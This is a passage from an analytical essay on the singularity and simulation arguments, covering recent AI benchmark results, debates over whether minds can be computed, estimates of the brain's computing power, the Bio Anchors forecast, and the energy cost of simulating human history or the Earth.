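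These proofs are examples of mathematics at the highest level, not early steps towards it. A follower of Dreyfus could still say that success in mathematics need not carry over to most human work, because in mathematics a machine can check each attempt and try again, and most human work doesn't allow this.

The Remote Labor Index tests this reply, because it consists of projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An AI agent succeeds on a project if people judge its result at least as good as the professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. About a year later, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent, and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 per cent.

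The choice of scale matters here too, since the success rate rose 17-fold and the odds of success rose 27-fold, while the failure rate fell by only two fifths. The current level is informative without these ratios, because a machine can now do about two in five of these jobs to a professional standard, and the jobs came from a market rather than being chosen because a computer could mark them. Lewis suggests that money may be the least bad yardstick for AI, and this index comes close to it. However, the index covers only work that one person can deliver as a file, and the best model still fails on most of that work.

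### Judgment and consistency

Models still lag on tasks that are closer to what the singularity argument depends on. In one of METR's new judgment tasks, models had to design tests of AI for METR's researchers, and the staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing tests and telling good arguments from bad ones are a large part of research, so a machine must be good at both to improve on its own design.

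The models are getting better at this as well. METR rated the test designs of the newest ones, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", after rating models "clearly below" it a year earlier. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that there are only a few judgment tasks. That is too few to establish a trend, so nobody can tell how fast the gap is closing. The abilities that improve most slowly may also be the ones with the least data.

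In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured a narrower form of judgment. They showed experienced researchers pairs of proposals for AI safety research, let them discuss their disagreements, and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers held strong views. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model's margin over chance was a little over a third of the human margin. Because the test measures agreement rather than correctness, a model with better taste than the researchers would also sometimes disagree with them, but ordinary error is the likelier explanation for a score of 60 per cent.

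There is also evidence that benchmark results overstate what models do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their employees give to AI to estimate the length of task on which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. Faisal gives his figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

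If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmark by only a year and a half at one doubling every 3.6 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and the benchmark will be a poor guide to real work at any date. Four months is a short period to extrapolate from, and Naam's benchmark horizons are themselves estimates, derived from scores on Epoch AI's index rather than METR's own tests of the models. This is still a serious warning, because it comes from the companies' own records.

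Reliability accounts for part of the difference. In METR's formula with β set to 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon reaches 80 per cent success on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99 per cent only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The 99 per cent figure matters most to someone deciding whether to leave a machine unsupervised, but the famous graph doesn't show it.

Kelly and colleagues (2026) studied the same weakness in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy but at least one AI model had got wrong. On a single attempt, the best five of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly. When they had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and slightly altered versions, their average fell to 86 per cent. For comparison, a model with an independent 3 per cent chance of error on each attempt would answer correctly five times in a row 86 per cent of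 the time. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a ceiling in this sense, because it had to succeed only once and a computer could confirm that it had. Ceilings are enough for Chalmers's argument wherever someone can check the results easily, since failed designs for a better machine only waste time. Where checking takes judgment, the floor matters as well.

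### From Pong to photorealistic games

A popular version of the simulation argument extrapolates from the wrong curve. At the Code Conference in June 2016, Elon Musk pointed out that in forty years video games had gone from Pong, which was two rectangles and a dot, to photorealistic three-dimensional worlds with millions of people playing at once. He argued that, given "any rate of improvement at all", games will become indistinguishable from reality. He added that people will play them on billions of devices, so the odds that we are in the original world are one in billions.

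Musk said that his conclusion would still follow if progress slowed to a thousandth of its current pace, since ten thousand years is nothing on the scale of evolution. But "any rate of improvement at all" does not guarantee that conclusion, because a quantity can improve for ever and stay below a fixed level, as the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … stays below 1 however many terms are added.

The larger problem is that games between Pong and 2016 improved at producing pictures and sound for a person outside the machine. Extending that curve to perfection gives a perfect display. The player is conscious but has an ordinary brain, and the characters on the screen need no more inner life than the rectangles in Pong did. Such a game adds nothing to the number of simulated people in Bostrom's formula, however many copies run.

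Musk's odds require inhabitants whose minds run on the computer itself, and forty years of better graphics are no evidence that anyone can make such inhabitants. If we were instead players who had forgotten we were playing, each of us would have a brain outside the game, so at any moment there could be no more players than brains. A world of perfect games would then hold many deceived people, but not billions of them for each person who isn't playing.

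Bostrom's argument avoids this mistake because he starts from the processing in a brain and asks how much computing would reproduce it. Replacing the curve for images with one for the characters' behaviour could repair Musk's version. That curve was nearly flat in 2016 but has since become steep, as language models can now hold a conversation. It still measures what a character does, so the argument needs a separate premise that someone is having the character's experiences.

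## Checking the premise that minds and worlds can be computed

A machine that proves theorems shows that computation can do some of what minds do, but not that the machine experiences anything. The singularity argument assumes only that machines can do what minds do, while the simulation argument also assumes that simulated minds would have experiences.

Evidence that a computer can be intelligent is not automatically evidence that it can be conscious. Chalmers writes in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that complete knowledge of a system's physical structure might tell us whether it is alive and whether it is intelligent, but seems to leave open whether it is conscious. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort doubts about conscious computers into three levels: the outputs a system gives for its inputs, the method it uses to produce them, and the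 physical machinery that carries out the method. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, and two makes of laptop can run the same program. Intelligence, as Chalmers measures it, depends only on inputs and outputs, while consciousness might depend on any of the three levels.

### What Bostrom takes as given

Bostrom deliberately uses a weak version of substrate independence. He assumes that a computer running a suitable program would in fact be conscious, and that copying the brain's processing at about the level of synapses, the connections between neurons, is enough. He doesn't claim that substrate independence is a necessary truth, or that a program is conscious if it behaves like a human in every situation.

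Chemicals smaller than a synapse clearly affect thought and learning. Bostrom assumes that they affect experience only by influencing the brain's computation. If experience can't differ unless the firing of synapses differs, a simulation needs no detail finer than the synapse. Bostrom uses this conditional as an example, so it does not establish that the synapse is the right level of detail.

Bostrom gives little reason to believe the assumption that minds can be computed. He says that others have argued for it and that it is widely accepted, though "not entirely uncontroversial". This is reasonable in a short paper about something else, but it means the strength of the simulation argument depends on arguments he doesn't give. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes computational functionalism, the view that mental states are computational states, as probably dominant among computer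 scientists. It also divides the view into three claims that can be disputed separately. One is that the physical Church–Turing thesis holds for the brain, which means roughly that a computer could in principle compute whatever the brain does.

### Two reasons to doubt it

In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) treats substrate independence as a matter of degree and thinks there isn't much of it. He draws on the work of Bruno van Swinderen, who studies fly brains. In van Swinderen's picture, neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes, while slower electrical oscillations spread over large regions of the brain. The oscillations make individual neurons more or less likely to fire, and the spikes alter the oscillations. A slight difference in when a neuron fires can change which group of cells it forms a pattern with.

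A computer could store the strength of an oscillation at each point as a number in memory and update the numbers quickly. Godfrey-Smith objects that this represents an oscillation without producing one. If experience depends on the physical process, the computer has to contain some version of that process, with the right relations between its parts. He calls his picture of the brain a bet and says he can't show that substrate independence is false. He aims to show that the usual reasons for believing it are poor.

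Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi). Φ is high when the parts of a system affect one another so tightly that the whole can't be broken down into independent pieces. A network in which signals travel only forwards has a Φ of zero. Yet such a network can reproduce any pattern of inputs and outputs, so on this theory an unconscious system could match everything a conscious one does. Campero and colleagues describe three circuits, each made of three on-off units, that count to eight and then produce an output. The circuits behave identically but have different wiring and different values of Φ.

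According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch infer that a digitally simulated brain would not be conscious. An ordinary computer would probably divide into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs, according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021). But under the theory, an artificial brain, even one made of silicon, would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical parts affected one another as neurons do.

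Bostrom estimates how many minds a computer could run by dividing its operations per second by the number a brain needs. This assumes that one fast processor can run many minds in turn. If integrated information theory is right, that processor produces no experience, and posthumans would have to build brain-like hardware for each person.

Critics of the theory object that if an unconscious system could replace the conscious one without changing any outward response, the mechanisms that distinguish the two can't be needed to explain the evidence. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) replies that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, and that the substituted system would lack this check. A behavioural experiment can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect the same behaviour. This is a weakness in the theory, but functionalists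 can't use such an experiment to show that the simulated brain is conscious either.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers concedes that we have no idea how silicon could be conscious, but points out that the same is true of neurons. His main argument for functionalism is a thought experiment in which tiny machines replace your neurons one at a time, each responding to every input exactly as the original did. Your behaviour therefore never changes, and if you said you were conscious before, you still say so.

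Chalmers sees three possibilities for your consciousness:

- It vanishes suddenly at one replacement. We could then divide that step into smaller ones and ask again, until the loss either becomes gradual or hangs on a single minute component, which he thinks extremely unlikely.
- It fades. Halfway through, you might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed, so you would be badly out of touch with your own experience.
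- It stays. Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible, and concludes that the fully replaced brain is conscious.

If he is right, consciousness is one of the properties that a system keeps when its material changes but its causal organisation stays the same. Being a computer is another, so a simulated computer is a computer. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, because wetness depends on more than causal organisation.

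Godfrey-Smith rejects the assumption that a replacement could work exactly like the original neuron. Any real replacement would act a little early or late, or handle a few ions differently, and these differences would affect behaviour, even if they only made a hand move a millimetre further. The differences may add up as more neurons are replaced, and then there is no guarantee that experience stays the same.

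A functionalist can answer that the timing of living neurons also varies from moment to moment, without anyone's consciousness fading. A replacement then only has to match the neuron to within about that variation. This seems a good answer to the point about milliseconds. It doesn't deal with the oscillations, because if those matter, a replacement has to help produce them physically.

The thought experiment also supports less than Bostrom needs. Replacing each neuron with a chip in the same place would produce a silicon brain, which could be conscious even on integrated information theory. Bostrom needs a program on a general-purpose computer to be conscious too. Chalmers allows for this by letting the replacements be processes in a distant computer that communicate by radio. The behaviour would still be the same, but the two sides disagree about whether behaviour and abstract organisation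 are enough for consciousness.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) concludes that being digital neither rules out consciousness nor guarantees it. If consciousness depends on molecular biochemistry, a digital brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated chloroplast captures no sunlight. Campero and colleagues likewise find that many objections add conditions for digital consciousness without ruling it out. One such condition concerns timing. If someone paused a simulated person halfway through an experience for 1,000 years, would the experience stretch over the pause? A functionalist could reply that a simulation must keep to the right physical timing. Posthumans could then still simulate a lifetime, but not in a fraction of a second.

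The premise is therefore defensible but unproven, and Bostrom's formula applies only if it is true. None of these doubts affects the singularity argument.

### Estimating the brain's computing power

Both arguments also depend on how much computing a brain's work requires. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) checked his figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second, scaled up from the retina, against an estimate of the brain's memory. With 100 trillion synapses at one byte each, the brain holds 10¹⁴ bytes, and computers usually have about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. The agreement relies on a guess about how much a synapse stores and on how computer designers usually match memory to speed.

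Bostrom's alternative counts signals. In 1998, Bostrom multiplied four numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷,

which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He regarded this as close to an upper limit, because large groups of neurons often fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise, so much of the activity is redundant. By 2003 he was giving a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷.

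The most thorough review is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He thinks a neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Replacing Bostrom's rate of 100 with this range lowers the product to between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The assumed firing rate therefore accounts for most of the gap between Bostrom's and Moravec's estimates.

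Carlsmith prefers to model the signals that pass between cells. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he calculates that 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, at the firing rates he assumes, pass on between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes a second. If each spike takes between 1 and 100 operations to model, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He compares this with other methods, including one that starts from the traffic between neurons and scales up by the ratio of communication to arithmetic in supercomputers.

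| Method | Operations a second | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Retina as a detector of edges and motion, scaled up | 10¹² to 10¹⁵, depending on the scaling factor | Other work of the retina, such as anticipating motion and adapting to light |
| Neural networks that predict the retina's output, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | Differences between the retina and the rest of the brain; simpler models that might do as well |
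| Bostrom's synapse count | 10¹⁷ | Redundancy, which would lower it; fine timing, which could raise it tenfold |
| Signals between cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Electric fields and other slower signals, on the assumption that they add little |
| Image recognition, scaled up from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Any firm knowledge of how much of the visual cortex recognises images |
| Communication between neurons | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Any direct measure of computation |

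Carlsmith also used physics to estimate an upper limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ standard operations a second. This is not a strict limit, because the brain need not erase bits as computers do. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough, and puts the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

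These are estimates of what is enough to perform the brain's tasks. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge: that many bricks are enough, but a better design might need fewer. He does not require the machine to resemble the brain inside. The singularity argument doesn't require this either, but Bostrom's argument does, so Carlsmith's figures may be too low for it. If Godfrey-Smith is right about electrical oscillations, the row on signals between cells leaves out something essential to experience, even if the oscillations add nothing to performance.

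### From equal computing power to equal ability

Hardware met the forecasts. In the 1980s Moravec expected a 10,000-dollar computer to perform 10¹³ operations a second by 2020 or 2030. In 2020 a graphics chip at about that price performed 10¹⁴. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024, and the Fugaku supercomputer reached 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2020. By most of the estimates in the table, some computers had as much processing power as a brain by then, yet no AI of 2020 could do everything a brain can.

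They lacked software. In modern AI, developers produce software by training it, which takes far more computation than running the result. Carlsmith cites a neural network that took about 10¹⁰ operations to classify an image and 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around training. It became known as Bio Anchors, short for biological anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that she was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method had four steps:

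1. Estimate how much computation the brain performs.
2. Estimate how much it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that performs as much.
3. Reduce that figure year by year as algorithms improve.
4. Find the year in which developers can afford it, given falling prices and rising budgets.

The second step was very uncertain, so Cotra averaged several estimates. One was the amount of computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history. Others depended on whether the AI had to learn tasks that last seconds or years. Her median date was 2053.

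*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that most of Cotra's Bio Anchors model held up. Progress did come from computing power, and she was close on both spending and prices. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200 per cent. Her main source had studied image recognition, where the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70 per cent a year. She lowered this figure because she expected slower progress on a harder and broader task. Later research found faster progress on such tasks, because easy tasks have less room left for improvement.

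The review describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. A rough calculation shows how much one parameter matters. It assumes constant growth from 2020 in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6-fold | 22 |
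| The same, with algorithms improving 70% a year | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| The same, with algorithms improving 200% a year | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| All measured figures | 10.7-fold | 12 |

The full models behave similarly. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox used measured figures in Davidson's version and got 2030.

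The brain estimate, by contrast, has little effect on the forecast date, as in Moravec's forecasts. If the computation needed for training rises in proportion to the estimate, going from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's range (10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a factor of 10,000) delays the date by only about four years at the measured pace.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She also gave a chance of under 10 per cent to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn blamed this overconfidence partly on her use of single values instead of ranges for important rates.

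The review accepts the step from equal computing power to equal ability more readily than the evidence allows. That step needs a conversion rate between brains and AI, and Cotra guessed that AI would need roughly 300 times as much computation as a brain to do the same work. David Schneider-Joseph pointed out, in a comment repeated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, that she based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contain almost no information about the algorithms of 2020.

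An error there would shift the date by only a few years, provided that enough computation of this kind does produce human-level ability. The corrected date of 2030 agrees with what many people in AI now expect, but that agreement doesn't confirm that assumption. So far, events have tested the model's forecasts of computing power and efficiency, but not its claim about how much of each a human-level machine needs.

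### Does undecidability rule out a simulated universe?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that no computer, however large, could simulate the universe. They treat a finished theory of physics as a formal system, which is a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues conclude that a complete physics needs a "truth predicate" that certifies these unprovable truths and that no algorithm can supply. They say this predicate is part of nature and that a simulation, being an algorithm, would leave it out, so they call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible".

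In *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), Evan Redden replies that this confuses proving things about a system with running it. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. No algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever settle down. But a laptop can easily run the game, because each step only requires counting neighbours.

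Redden's reply succeeds, and it also applies to the physical examples. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every possible quantum material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next, but that result concerns idealised materials of unlimited size. A simulation only has to compute what a finite amount of matter does over a finite time.

Faizal and colleagues also rely on a theorem about complexity by Gregory Chaitin, which they state too strongly. The theorem is that a system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain bound. A computer can still print such strings, for instance by listing every string of a given length. Faizal and colleagues write that a system can't decide any sentence above a certain complexity. But if *n* is an enormous random number, the sentence "*n* = *n*" is as complex as *n* and trivial to prove.

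Simulation is ruled out only if the universe has to solve an uncomputable problem to get from one moment to the next. Redden notes that nobody has found a process that does this. Faizal and colleagues get one by assuming that their truth predicate is physically real. They support this partly with an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that people can recognise that some formal systems are consistent even though those systems cannot prove it themselves. But computers can do something similar, since a program with stronger axioms can prove that a weaker system is consistent. Nobody has shown that people can recognise the consistency of whatever system describes their own thinking.

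Observation alone could not settle whether minds and worlds can be computed, because for any finite list of measurements there is a program that reproduces it. The best evidence against the premise would be a well-tested theory whose equations no digital computer could solve even approximately. Mathematicians have found differential equations with uncomputable solutions, but Campero and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether brains use anything like them.

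An uncomputable universe would not refute Bostrom's argument, because the argument doesn't require simulating the universe in full detail. Faizal and colleagues wrongly say that he assumes an algorithm could generate every physical truth. He calls it "obviously infeasible" to simulate the whole universe down to the quantum level without radically new physics. His simulation only has to keep its inhabitants from noticing anything odd. It can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in what a microscope shows when somebody looks. If somebody notices a mistake, the simulators can edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation.

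These shortcuts work for everything except brains, whose processing the simulation has to copy faithfully. Undecidability therefore threatens the simulation argument only if neurons depend on a process that no computer can imitate closely enough, and if that process affects experience. Chalmers accepts that such a process would make an exact computational copy of a brain impossible. Faizal and colleagues point to a proposal by Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff that thinking uses the collapse of quantum states. Bostrom called Penrose and Hameroff's idea of a quantum brain implausible in 1998, but gave no argument.

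## Working out what a simulated world would cost

Bostrom's simulators have to copy every human brain faithfully. The computing power this takes limits N, the average number of ancestor simulations run by an interested civilisation. His argument works only if N is very large. He estimates the computing power required in a footnote, which contains an arithmetic error.

### Bostrom's sum, line by line

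The footnote multiplies four numbers:

- 100 billion people, roughly everyone who has ever lived
- 50 years of life for each person
- 30 million seconds in a year
- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain

Multiplying the first three figures gives 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life. Multiplying that by the estimates of the brain's operations per second gives 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. Bostrom gives 10³³ to 10³⁶, which is at least ten times too low. *The emergence of the physical world from information processing* (2010) repeats the mistake, claiming that fewer than 10³⁶ calculations could simulate all of human history.

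The correction does not weaken Bostrom's argument. He considers a computer of planetary mass that performs 10⁴² operations a second, a rough estimate from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury. Even at the corrected upper figure, that machine would simulate one human history in 15 millionths of a second, or about 67,000 histories every second. If each brain needed 10²¹ operations a second, a level that Carlsmith thinks more than 90 per cent likely to be enough, one history would still take 0.15 seconds.

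The estimate covers only brains. Bostrom argues that the senses add little, because a person takes in at most about 10⁸ bits a second. He doesn't estimate the computation needed for the weather, the furniture or the system that monitors everyone's beliefs to hide mistakes. But even if these took a million times as much computation as the brains, the planetary computer would need only 15 seconds for each history.

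The computing power needed to simulate computers is harder to dismiss, because Bostrom thinks the simulators may have to reproduce them down to single logic elements. On his lowest brain estimate, simulating a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second takes at least as much computing power as simulating ten people. Bostrom suggests that simulators could stop a simulated civilisation from using too much computing power, or end the simulation soon after the civilisation starts to do so. Most civilisations would then never run simulations of their own, so people who believe they are simulated should not expect their descendants to become posthuman.

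### From operations to energy

Counting operations shows how long a given computer would take, but someone also has to power it. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a minimum energy cost for erasing information. A bit of memory can hold a 0 or a 1. Erasing it sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings have to gain what the memory loses, and they gain it as heat. The minimum heat per erased bit is

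*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, a warm day, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives the same limit as 3.5 × 10¹³ bit operations per erg, an erg being a ten-millionth of a joule. Experimenters verified the principle in 2012, in work cited by *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026).

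If each operation erases one bit, the operations in Bostrom's corrected upper figure would require 4.3 × 10¹⁶ joules, or about 12 terawatt-hours. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, puts world energy use in 2010 at 539 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), and annual use is now around 620 exajoules. At the current rate, the world uses 12 terawatt-hours in 37 minutes.

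Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws about 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 240 million times Landauer's minimum. The next table shows how long one ancestor simulation would take at each efficiency, assuming the upper figure of 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. The table uses 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun's output, of which the Earth intercepts about one part in two billion.

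| Power supply | At the H100's efficiency | At Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| World energy use today (2 × 10¹³ watts) | 17,000 years | 37 minutes |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth (1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts) | 2 years | a quarter of a second |
| Everything the Sun emits (3.8 × 10²⁶ watts) | 0.03 seconds | a ten-billionth of a second |

Bostrom's extrapolation has to cover the gap between 17,000 years and 37 minutes, a factor of 240 million. A civilisation could close it by doubling chip efficiency about 28 times, by using a larger energy supply with today's chips, or by combining the two. Bostrom relies heavily on better chips. Drexler's sugar-cube computer, with its 10²¹ instructions a second, would need 3 watts at Landauer's limit if each instruction erased one bit. At the H100's efficiency, it would need 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power station.

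At one erasure per operation, the planetary computer would draw 2.9 × 10²¹ watts even at Landauer's limit, about 17,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A surface at 300 K radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so to shed the heat the machine would need a radiator as big as the surface of the Sun. If it ran hotter it could shed heat faster, but each erasure would use more energy. In a study of planet-sized computers that Bostrom cites, Sandberg explains that spreading a machine out makes it easier to cool but harder to supply with energy, and slows it down because signals have further to travel.

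Bostrom doesn't need this machine. A computer running at Landauer's limit and powered only by the sunlight that reaches the Earth would perform about 6 × 10³⁷ operations a second, enough for four human histories a second, or more than 100 million a year. Centauri Dreams reports a calculation by Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and their team that if computing keeps growing at its current rate, in about a century it would need more power than the Earth receives. Growth in computing therefore has to stop, but Bostrom's argument only requires computing to reach a certain level first.

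The energy efficiency of computers matters much more if a civilisation uses only the sunlight that reaches its planet. With chips like the H100 and all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, a million ancestor simulations would take two million years. With the Sun's whole output, the same chips would finish them in under eight hours. Someone who rejects the simulation argument because they think efficiency will stall must therefore also doubt that any civilisation will collect a large share of its star's light.

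In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a second physical limit, this one on speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* needs at least π*ħ* ÷ 2*E* to change into a distinguishable state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2*E* ÷ π*ħ* operations a second. For one kilogram of matter, with all of its mass counted as energy, the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. But if each of those operations erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off as much heat as nearly 4,000 suns. In practice, energy supply and cooling would therefore limit a computer to speeds far below Lloyd's figure.

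### Vazza's three simulations

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same physics, because he priced the physical world instead of its inhabitants. He began with the *holographic principle*, according to which the most information a region can hold depends on its surface area and not its volume. For a sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E*, the maximum number of bits is

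*I* = 2π*ER* ÷ (*ħc* ln 2),

where *c* is the speed of light. He then charged Landauer's price for each bit, at 2.7 K, the temperature of the radiation left over from the big bang. This is generous to the simulators, since the price rises with temperature.

| What the computer simulates | Finest detail (cm) | Bits | Energy to encode it once (joules) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in the visible universe |
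| The Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² | About half of what a cluster of 330,000 suns would yield if all its mass became energy |
| A coarser Earth | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ | Two minutes of the Sun's output |

The finest detail in the first two rows is the Planck length, which is far smaller than anything people can measure. Each time step would take roughly the same amount of energy again. After about a million steps, simulating the Earth in full detail would have used up the mass-energy of the whole Milky Way.

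For the coarser Earth, Vazza tried to include only the detail needed to match observations. Very energetic cosmic rays reveal finer detail, but only in the atmosphere, roughly the top hundred kilometres of the simulation. Neutrinos pass through the whole planet, and detectors have recorded one with an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. Vazza takes its wavelength, 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm, as the coarsest grid spacing that the Earth's interior can have.

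An advanced civilisation could gather two minutes of sunlight, so the obstacle in this case is time. Light crosses one cell of that grid in 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, and the computer has to update every bit that often. Vazza considers the fastest computer he can imagine, a black hole about a nanometre in radius with the mass of an asteroid. Depending on its temperature, it would need 4.2 × 10¹³ or 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds to simulate one second on Earth. He converts the shorter time to 14 million years, but the correct figure is 1.3 million. The longer time is about 100 million years, so the error doesn't affect his conclusion that the simulation would be useless.

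He also tries a longer time step of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, close to the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. At his processing speeds, a simulated second would take between three minutes and three and a half hours. That is slow but no longer absurd, and simulators might not need it to run faster. His remaining objection is that running the simulation in real time would take as much power as a quasar, concentrated in a microscopic black hole.

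The calculation is sound for what it covers, apart from slips of this kind. But the coarser Earth needs about 4 × 10⁸² operations for each simulated second, while copying 8.3 billion brains at Bostrom's highest estimate needs 8 × 10²⁶, which is smaller by a factor of 5 × 10⁵⁵. No dispute about the efficiency of computers could account for a gap that large. The gap comes almost entirely from Vazza's decision to compute the Earth's entire interior at all times, at the resolution needed for the most energetic particles that reach it.

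### What each reply costs in testability

Bostrom replied in 2025 that critics who assume a fully comprehensive simulation "miss the point", and named Vazza as an example. In his account, the simulators would fill in most details only when somebody looks, as some computer games create a landscape when a player walks into it. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal, and *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* summarises their case that the target of a simulation is experience, not physics. A preprint, *Astrophysical Constraints … from a Biological Point of View* (2026), similarly proposes a simulation that responds to events and observers rather than computing everything continuously.

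Edge and Brown are right that a simulator doesn't need to compute the rock inside the Earth. Vazza could answer that people do look inside the Earth, using neutrinos, but they see only a pattern of flashes in a detector, and the simulator need only give those flashes the right energies and directions. Edge and Brown go too far when they suggest that simulating experience might take very little computation because people process only about ten bits a second. That figure measures how fast people turn what they perceive into decisions and actions, not how much processing the brain does to get there, and Bostrom's premise about consciousness requires the simulators to copy that processing.

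If a simulation adds detail only on demand, the hypothesis is much harder to test. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2014), in *Constraints on the universe as a numerical simulation*, extrapolated from the growth of physicists' own simulations, which divide space into a grid. They worked out that inhabitants of such a grid might see the most energetic cosmic rays arrive more often from some directions than from others, following the grid's axes. According to Vazza's account of their result, the cosmic rays seen so far require any grid to be finer than about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ cm. Bostrom dismisses the test because superintelligent simulators would be unlikely to use such a crude method, and human physicists already know how to remove most of the effect.

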